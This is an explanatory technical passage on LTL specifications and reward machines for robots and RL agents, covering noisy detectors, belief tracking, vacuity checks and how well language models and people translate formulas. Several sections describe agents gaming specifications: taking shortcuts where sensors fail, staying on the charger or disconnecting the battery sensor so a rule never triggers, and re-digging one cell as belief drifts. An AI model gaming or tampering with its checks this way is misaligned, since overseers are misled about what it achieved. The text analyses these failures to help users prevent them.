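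## When the propositions are detected wrongly

The formula `G not hot` constrains the robot's trace, which on a physical robot contains whatever the detectors report. If the heat sensor is broken and never reports "hot", the robot can drive through the hot cell on every trip and still satisfy the formula. If the agent's rewards also come from the detected labels, training will favour shortcuts through places where the sensor fails, because they don't reduce the agent's reward.

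Much of the research on agents that follow LTL instructions does not address this problem. Jackermeier and colleagues write, "We assume a (known) labelling function", and also assume they know which labels can occur. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) note that work on learning reward machines also assumes perfect labels, and they call this assumption "unrealistic".

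### How one false reading can decide a whole run

If the heat sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently each time, a program that applies its test once, at the end of the run, is wrong 1% of the time. But the automaton reads every label, and a single false "hot" moves it permanently to "violated". The chance of at least one false alarm is about 21% for the 22-command tour and $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, for a run of 100 steps.

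A goal predicate is safer only if the program checks it once. A robot that stops as soon as its detector reports "lab" is also exposed to detection errors at every step, because the first false "lab" ends its errand.

The effect of an error depends on the automaton's state. While the automaton is in "waiting for sample", a false "sample" sends the robot to the lab too early and a false "lab" counts as a violation, but a false "dock" has no effect. If the detector misses the sample store, the robot can wait there for another reading, but if it misses the hot cell, the violation may never be detected.

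On infinite runs, even rare detection errors can determine whether a formula is satisfied. If every detector gives false positives at some constant rate, the detected trace violates `G not hot` with probability 1, however careful the robot is. It also satisfies `G F dock` with probability 1, even if the robot never leaves the far corner.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) measured how quickly detection errors accumulate. The agent had to visit six coloured shapes on a grid, red before blue and blue before green. Randomly flipping each of the five propositions at rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% put the reward machine in a wrong state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes, respectively.

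### Keeping a probability for each automaton state

A program can keep a probability for every automaton state instead of committing to one. These probabilities are called a belief. If the detector gives a probability for each possible label, the update is short:

```python
def update(belief, labels):              # labels: (probability, label) pairs
    new = dict.fromkeys(belief, 0)
    for q, b in belief.items():
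        for p, label in labels: new[delta(q, label)] += b * p
    return new
```

This treats each reading as new evidence, which is often wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must deliver gold but can't reliably tell it from iron pyrite. The robot digs in a cell that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. Its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In the experiment, the agent learned to dig in the same cell repeatedly.

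Li and colleagues compared this independent updating with the naive method, which takes the detector's best guess as true, and with a method that trains a neural network to predict the reward machine's state from the entire history. In three of the four environments, the detectors were neural networks trained on 2,000 labelled episodes, so the noise came from their actual mistakes and was not set at a fixed rate. The history-based method performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them.

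The other two methods had mixed results and sometimes failed badly. In a driving task, the naive agent often reversed through a red light because its forward-facing camera could not see the light. In a cleaning task, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the foyer. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the agent counted that chance again at every step until it was nearly sure that the unseen kitchen was clean.

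The same can happen to the grid robot without a single alarm. Tracking a belief makes the error gradual instead of sudden, but does not prevent it. If each reading without an alarm leaves a 1% probability that the cell was hot, `update` puts 63% of the belief on "violated" after 100 steps.

A realistic prior helps when the sensor reading is quiet. Suppose the sensor is right 99% of the time and the robot is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, one of which is hot. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is in the hot cell after a quiet reading is about 0.01%, which adds up to about 1% over 100 steps with quiet readings. But an alarm is correct only half the time, because false alarms from the 99 cool cells are as common as true ones from the hot cell.

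The history-based method avoids double counting, but its training data must include the machine's true states, and each new task requires retraining. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a ready-made detector in the driving task. On 100 recorded runs, it was nearly as useful for tracking the machine's state as a detector trained on true labels.

### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

An agent may also have to learn the reward machine from experience, with only noisy labels as evidence of what happened. Parać and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called Prob-IRM. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to continuous worlds.

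The newer version samples ten possible traces from the label probabilities of each recorded run. A logic-based learning program then finds the machine that minimizes the sum of its size and a penalty for every sampled trace it classifies wrongly. The program can therefore treat a rare trace as a sensor error when explaining it would require a more complicated machine. The agent trains with the learned machine and learns a new one if the belief at the end of its episodes differs too much from the actual outcomes.

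Both papers give the noise level as the probability that a detection is correct, which makes the sensors sound worse than they are. In the 2026 paper's example, an office has two coffee machines in 108 cells, and when a sensor with 99% accuracy detects a coffee machine, it is right only 65% of the time. By the same calculation, a sensor whose detections are right 80% of the time errs on only about 0.5% of steps.

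The 2026 experiments made the detector for the first required event noisy, at levels of 0.9 and 0.8. (In one task, where two events could come first, both detectors were noisy.) Prob-IRM was compared with three baselines:

- An agent with a correct, handwritten machine did about as well in the end and learned faster. The main exception was a task with four places to visit in order, where Prob-IRM fell behind at 0.8.
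- An earlier learning method that trusts its labels did well on most tasks without noise and much worse with it.
- A recurrent neural network without a machine never solved the office tasks reliably, though it learned some tasks in a world of moving balls.

Noise in every sensor is harder to handle. In the 2024 experiments, the method worked reliably down to a level of about 0.75 on a simple task, but at 0.5 it did not finish within 24 hours. In 2026, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one on the same task. Small probabilities of false readings added up in the handwritten machine's accepting state until the program ended the episode too early, while the learned machine accumulated them more slowly.

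Longer tasks are also harder to learn. At 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five, because the chance of recording a successful run without errors shrinks exponentially with the run's length. The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, for instance because a person checks.

### Vision-language models as detectors

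A vision-language model answers questions about images, so it can detect propositions without task-specific training. Parac and Ardon asked Gemma-4-31B about one proposition at a time, such as whether a drawer was open, and trained a small, fast network on its answers. A language model can also write the reward machine, but Parac and Ardon trained the agents with machines written by experts.

On the grid of coloured shapes, 99.6% of the answers were correct, but about one in 18 positive answers was wrong because the propositions were rarely true. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, accuracy was 99.3% for "the cube is in the drawer" but only 59.0% for "the window is fully open", which is lower than the 63.9% that always answering "no" would have achieved.

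The belief update corrects some of these errors using known facts about the scene. Every shape on the grid has a colour, so a report of "red" without "circle" or "triangle" is suspicious. In a worked example, the detector detects 90% of true propositions and falsely reports 5% of the others. If it reports only "red", the belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object stays at 94%. If it reports "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached one rises to 84%.

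The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed its task:

| Task and source of errors | Labels taken as true | Independent updating | Belief with known facts | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six shapes in order, 0.5% flipped | 84% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Six shapes in order, 2% flipped | 55% | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Six shapes in order, 5% flipped | 16% | 0% | 52% | 99% |
| Open drawer and window, Gemma | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
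| Close and lock both, Gemma | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer, Gemma | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window, Gemma | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Independent updating did worse than trusting the labels in most rows, because it had no realistic prior and its belief drifted. In the four robot-arm tasks, the first two methods also used machines without the extra states that record what is unlocked, which may explain part of the difference.

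The labels only partly explain the weak result for closing and locking, since a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same labels and rewards. Asking Gemma to judge the whole task at once worked much worse than asking about single propositions. Agents trained on the whole-task judgments succeeded in 73% of episodes at opening the drawer and window, and in none at the task with the cube and the window.

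The belief update also needs the detector's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimated from a small set of labelled runs. Assuming half the true error rate did not reduce performance on the grid. Assuming twice the true rate reduced it only slightly when 2% of labels were flipped, but when 5% were flipped, the agent never completed the task.

### Inferring the labels from behaviour

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labelling function and the machine's transitions together, without a detector, by observing an agent that already performs the task well. If two histories end in the same environment state but the agent then behaves differently, the machine must be in a different state after each. For example, the grid robot at (1, 1) goes north before it has visited the sample store and east afterwards. A logic solver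 searches for a labelling function and a machine for which every such pair of histories ends in different machine states.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the robot's 100 cells and four automaton states, this is 1,600 steps. There are enormously many possible histories of that length, so an active version of the method requests more histories as needed. The demonstrations are on small grids.

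The method assumes exact knowledge of the world's states, its transition probabilities and the agent's policy. The labels it finds have no names, so someone still has to recognise that one of them means "lab". It therefore suits a user who wants to know what task a competent agent is performing, rather than one who needs an agent for a given task.

### Labels computed from a symbolic state

With a symbolic world model, a labelling function written as code, such as the robot's `L`, is exact relative to the model. So are reward machine conditions that read the state variables directly. Any error comes from the step that infers the state from the robot's sensors.

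Suppose the robot tracks its position by counting its own commands. On the tour, it leaves the lab with one "north" and then drives west along row 1. If the wheels slip on that "north" and the robot doesn't notice, it drives west along row 0 instead, through the hot cell. The labels come from the estimated position, so they don't record the hot cell. If the robot survives the heat, its last command, "south", has no effect at the edge. It then ends at the dock as the model predicted, so its final position doesn't reveal the error.

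The model can also help to correct such errors. Li and colleagues prove that acting with uncertain labels is equivalent to a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only clues to the true state. The hidden states are the pairs of the product model. A program with the transition probabilities $P$, the labelling function $L$ and the probability $P(o \mid s')$ of each sensor reading $o$ can therefore update a belief over these pairs directly:

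$$b'(s',q') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_{(s,q)\,:\;\delta(q,\,L(s'))\,=\,q'} P(s,a,s')\; b(s,q)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. On the robot's floor, the program updates at most 394 pairs.

The probability that a heat alarm is correct now depends on where the robot can be. With the 99% accurate sensor and wheels that slip on one command in ten, an alarm after one "east" command from the dock must be false, because the hot cell is three moves away. After three such commands, the robot is in the hot cell with probability 0.729 before the sensor reading and 0.996 after an alarm.

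For this to work, the model needs a variable for anything that makes errors repeat. The mining robot's model would have to record what each cell contains, so that digging in the same cell twice doesn't count as two independent chances of gold.

The update also relies on the map. If someone puts a heater at (7, 5), the program will treat every alarm there as false, because the model contains no hot cell nearby. Repeated alarms in one place are therefore a reason to stop the robot and check the model.

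## Writing specifications and reading them correctly

Even with perfect labels and a correct model, an agent can only pursue the specification it receives. Both people and language models often make mistakes when they translate an intention into a formula or work out what a formula means. These mistakes can leave an agent's objective unclear to the people using it, even though advocates of temporal logic often recommend it for its clarity, since a formula has one exact meaning that anyone can inspect.

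### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

"Every request is eventually answered" is true if no request ever comes. Its LTL form is `G (request -> F answer)`, and an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. The battery rule `G (low -> F dock)` has the same form. The grid model has no battery and `L` never returns "low", so a model checker would confirm the rule for any policy, including one that parks the robot in the far corner.

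Engineers call this a *vacuous* pass. To detect one, a program replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and checks again. Replacing `F dock` with `false` gives `G (low -> false)`, which is equivalent to `G not low`. If this also holds on every run, the battery never runs low, and the original rule passes whether or not the agent docks. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the battery runs low. The original rule holds on that run too, so the user can inspect it to see how the agent satisfies the rule.

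Vacuous passes are common. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced the check for hardware designs in the 1990s. They reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem.

The check misses some mistakes, such as misspelled propositions. If a user writes `G not hott` instead of `G not hot`, the formula holds on every run, but the check doesn't flag it because the formula would fail if "hott" were ever true. A simpler test finds this mistake by listing the labels of all reachable states and reporting any proposition in the formula that never occurs.

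A formula can also leave out half of a requirement and still pass both tests. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, here called e and h. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula of this form:

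```
G ((active and not e and not h) -> X override)
```

Under either condition the left-hand side is false, so the formula holds even if the override is permitted, which the requirement prohibits. A vacuity check would still pass the formula as long as the left-hand side is true at other times. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. Across all 450 translations, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 errors that could make a formula true even though the system breaks the requirement.

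### Agents that avoid the condition

A person who writes `G (low -> F dock)` imagines a robot that works, runs low on battery and returns to its dock, but an optimising agent may satisfy the formula in a different way.

Suppose the model does have a battery, and after each low-battery warning the robot has a 99% chance of reaching the dock before it runs out of power. If the robot keeps working until each warning, it satisfies the rule through ten warnings with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and through infinitely many with probability 0. If it never leaves the charger, it gets no warnings and satisfies the rule with probability 1. A planner that maximises only the probability of satisfying this rule will therefore leave the robot on the charger. Disconnecting the battery sensor also satisfies the rule with probability 1 if the labels come from that sensor. Similarly, an agent that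 must answer every request can satisfy its specification by closing the inbox so that no requests arrive.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to avoid the condition. A robot that recharges before its battery runs low also never triggers the rule. Adding `G F lab` rules out the robot that sits on the charger but still allows the one that recharges early. It doesn't rule out tampering with the sensor, so the user also has to keep the battery reading out of the agent's control. The user can at least detect that the rule was never triggered by running a vacuity check on the runs of the chosen policy rather than on all runs of the model.

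### Testing whether two formulas mean the same

Measuring how well a language model translates English into LTL requires comparing its formula with a reference. Comparing the text doesn't work, since `G not hot` and `F not hot` have different meanings but differ in only one of nine characters.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes the standard equivalence test, which looks for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$, a program builds Büchi automata for $\varphi \land \neg\psi$ and $\neg\varphi \land \psi$. If neither automaton accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the program can return an accepted trace as proof that they differ. For the robot's order clauses and the shorter `F (sample and F lab)`, it could return {lab}, {sample}, {lab}, …, which satisfies only the shorter formula.

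A user with a new requirement has no reference formula to compare a translation against, but a program can still reject a translation that doesn't parse, that no trace satisfies, or that every trace satisfies. Quansah and Bonnah found that these checks caught 28.4% of their translator's mistakes. The rest were sensible-looking formulas with the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 of these, 41 had an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, and 28 had "until" in place of one of its variants or the reverse. Their translator, built on a model with 3 billion parameters, was right on 27.8% of its test requirements, so a stronger model may make a different mix of mistakes.

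### How well language models translate

Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark of 897 distinct formulas, compared with 42 and 61 in two earlier benchmarks. They generated the formulas at random, with up to ten propositions, and discarded any that were contradictory or always true. They then used fixed rules to turn each formula into literal English and had three language models paraphrase it.

Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly without examples and 69.0% with six examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% and 66.8%. The weakest of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 44.5% and 46.7%.

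Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues estimated the effect of each measure of complexity with the others held fixed. Increasing the size of the formula's automaton by one standard deviation cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half, and increasing the size of the formula itself by one standard deviation cut them by about a third. The length of the English sentence had little effect.

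These scores don't directly predict how often a model would misread an ordinary user. Few people would ask for a randomly generated formula, and some of the benchmark's English was faulty. The researchers reviewed the sentences that all five models got wrong and, in the process, rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The reference formulas also follow a very literal convention. In one of the prompt's examples, the English sentence means that if p holds, q must always hold from that point on. The reference is `p -> G q`, which, like `low -> F dock`, applies only if its condition holds at the start. Many readers would expect `G (p -> G q)`, which the benchmark would count as wrong.

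Newer models do better. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports one run each of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks. The team also tested language models of up to 3 billion parameters that they had trained for the task, and their own translator, which picks from fixed options instead of generating text.

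| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best small language model | Fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands (678 sentences) | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Coloured regions, new formula shapes (1,992) | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover (599) | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% | 95.4% |

The sentences about coloured regions come from Bayat and colleagues, who had measured 48.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on such sentences. The two tests used different selections of sentences and different prompts, so some of the difference may not be due to progress.

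Some earlier work reports accuracies of 95% or more in translating sentences into formulas. The VLTL benchmark, for example, has 43 formula templates, which its makers turned into many sentences by swapping names and rewording. A translator trained on such sentences may have seen the template of every test formula, and then only has to recognise the template and fill in the names. When Schön and colleagues trained their translator on sentences whose formula shapes did not occur in the test, it got 44.1% right. In the training run they analysed, 96% of the errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding generated sentences with more varied shapes to the training data raised the score to 66.3%.

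The small number of templates can't be the whole explanation, because the five general-purpose models that Bayat and colleagues tested scored only 62% to 76% on VLTL's own formulas. Training on the benchmark's wording or using prompts written for it probably explains some of the rest.

Later steps rarely failed once a requirement had been translated into the correct formula. Bayat and colleagues obtained a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements that their software could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

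### Reward machines written by language models

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write the whole reward machine. For most tasks, they gave GPT-4o an English description and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o returned the machine's states and rewards, a labelling function in Python, and a short English instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticised the result over several rounds, and a person could correct it. The agent's policy took the instruction for the machine's current state as an extra input.

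In one of the harder grid tasks, the agent had to find a key, open a door, find a second key in the next room and open a second door, with a reward only at the end. On this task and two others of similar length, the agent with the reward machine earned close to the maximum reward, while an agent without one, an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly all failed. In a Minecraft-like world, the agent with the machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the agent without it made hardly any progress. The machine also raised the success rate on most of the simulated robot-arm tasks. An agent trained on two tasks could carry out a third made of similar steps without further training. The results are averages over three training runs.

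The machines clearly helped with training, but this is weaker evidence that they were correct. The agents received the environment's own reward as well as the machine's, so they were still rewarded for finishing the real task if the machine was slightly wrong. A user who relies on the machine alone doesn't have this protection. The main comparisons were also with agents that had no machine, rather than a handwritten one. For a further 1,000 tasks, Creus Castanver and colleagues had another language model judge whether the generated machines and code were correct. Larger models did better, but the judge could also make mistakes.

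### Learning the formula from examples

A user who can't write a formula may still recognise good and bad behaviour. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* starts with a few labelled traces and lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that fits them. It then finds a trace that satisfies only one of two candidate formulas and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable, so either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

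In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the learner's best guess is that a delivery must follow every pickup at some later step. It shows the user the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which satisfies this guess. The user rejects the trace, and this rules out the guess.

The learner found a correct formula for all 36 targets in every run, from up to 5.1 million candidates. Including the initial examples, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when traces could be arbitrary and 12.5 in four standard test environments. But the user was simulated by a program that never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one. A wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula, and a person who judges 95% of traces correctly would get 16 in a row right only 44% of the time.

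Well-chosen traces matter because random ones expose few wrong formulas. A faster version of the learner, which compared fewer candidates, returned 135 wrong formulas in the test environments. Sixty random runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21.

Other methods infer a formula from recorded demonstrations, labelled as good or bad, without asking questions. Because the recordings may contain errors, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every trace that differs from a recorded one in at most $k$ readings. They then look for the smallest formula that fits at least one version of each recording. The robot's 22-command tour has 92 readings, four at each of 23 steps, which gives 93 possible versions for $k = 1$ and 4,279 for $k = 2$. The method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than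 an existing learner did.

Vacuity is also a problem when specifications are learned from demonstrations. If the battery never runs low in any recording, `G (low -> F dock)` and `G (low -> F lab)` fit the data equally well.

### How well people read formulas

Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi studied what people get wrong about LTL in *Little Tricky Logic* (2023). Over two years, they ran three written surveys and a round in which people thought aloud. Participants, who were students and researchers in fields such as formal methods and robotics, translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied a formula.

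Both groups made similar mistakes, and most errors came from translating English into LTL. One typical mistake was to leave out a G because it seemed implied, as in writing `low -> F dock` for a rule that should always apply. Another was to treat "until" as if its right-hand side might never happen. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), found that even experts made mistakes about LTLf.

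In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann showed 62 people signal temporal logic rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked whether an agent that followed the rules would always avoid harm and complete its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their accuracy differed little whether they saw the rules as formulas, in English or as a decision tree. They tended to accept whatever specification they saw, so they did better on valid specifications than on faulty ones. People with a background in formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident.

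In a 2024 follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues had some participants work through examples of the agent's behaviour, with or without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and working through examples, with or without feedback, did not produce significantly different accuracy from only reading the rules.

These experiments are strong evidence against relying on people to approve an agent's specification by looking at it. They don't show that people misunderstand a short formula such as `G not hot`, because the participants had to foresee every behaviour that a set of rules allows. A model checker can do that when a model exists. Judging whether a single run is acceptable should be much easier for people.

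### Patterns, back-translation and example traces

One remedy is to offer a fixed set of patterns, such as "visit", "avoid" and "patrol", each with a formula that an expert has checked. The fixed-options translator of Schön and colleagues does this on two of the three benchmarks. It answers questions such as "must the robot avoid a place?" and "which place?", and a program assembles the formula from the answers. On the mine rover benchmark, where all commands are built from eleven families of patterns, the translator came within two percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 and ran on a Raspberry Pi. Eight patterns covered 674 of the 678 robot errands, but the researchers chose those patterns after inspecting the reference formulas.

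A pattern also captures only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. This catalogue translates "visit street 5, then house 4" as `F (street_5 and F house_4)`, which, like `F (sample and F lab)`, also allows a visit to the second place before the first. A user who wants to rule that out has to notice this and add another pattern.

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to approve it. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed rules, so the English follows the formula's structure exactly. But the back-translation can be as ambiguous as the original sentence. `F (sample and F lab)` roughly becomes "eventually the robot is at the sample store and eventually it is at the lab". A user who wants the store first could easily approve that. The capture-the-flag result for rules in English also suggests caution. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user approval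 to future work. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend pictures that show a formula on a timeline, but they did not test these on users.

An example trace shows a user how two candidate formulas differ. The user can answer a question such as "May the robot go to the lab, then to the store, then back to the lab?" without knowing any logic. The equivalence test produces such a trace automatically whenever two formulas differ in meaning, so a user could have a language model translate a sentence several times and then answer questions only about the differences. The test is also needed to tell differences in meaning from differences in style. In the study of software requirements, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model but the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. Comparing translations can't reveal a mistake that they all share, and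 the same limit applies to comparing several versions of a world model.

### Hard rules and soft preferences

Users may also want to say how strict each requirement is. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people fill in rule templates for everyday plans and set each rule's strictness with a slider. A model checker then tests plans written by GPT-4 against the rules. In a study with 12 participants, this improved participants' ratings of the plans and the system, but they found it hard to tell what a given slider value would do.

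The successor system, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the slider with two categories. Users write constraints in plain English and mark each one as hard or soft. For a family holiday, "take medication after meals" could be hard and "keep a relaxing pace" soft. A model checker tests the hard constraints, and a language model rates each plan from one to five stars on the soft ones. The distinction raised participants' ratings of usefulness, performance and satisfaction, but these ratings don't measure whether participants understood their own rules.

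The paper reports 83% accuracy for its LTL translations, but this figure measures text similarity on 36 rules and can't be compared with the equivalence scores above. Most of the errors were wrongly named propositions. A few translations dropped part of a condition. One rule required the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but its formula only required a snack at some point. The model checker also checks GPT-4's translation of the plan into its input language, not the original plan. A hard rule can therefore fail without warning if a language model mistranslates either the rule or the plan.
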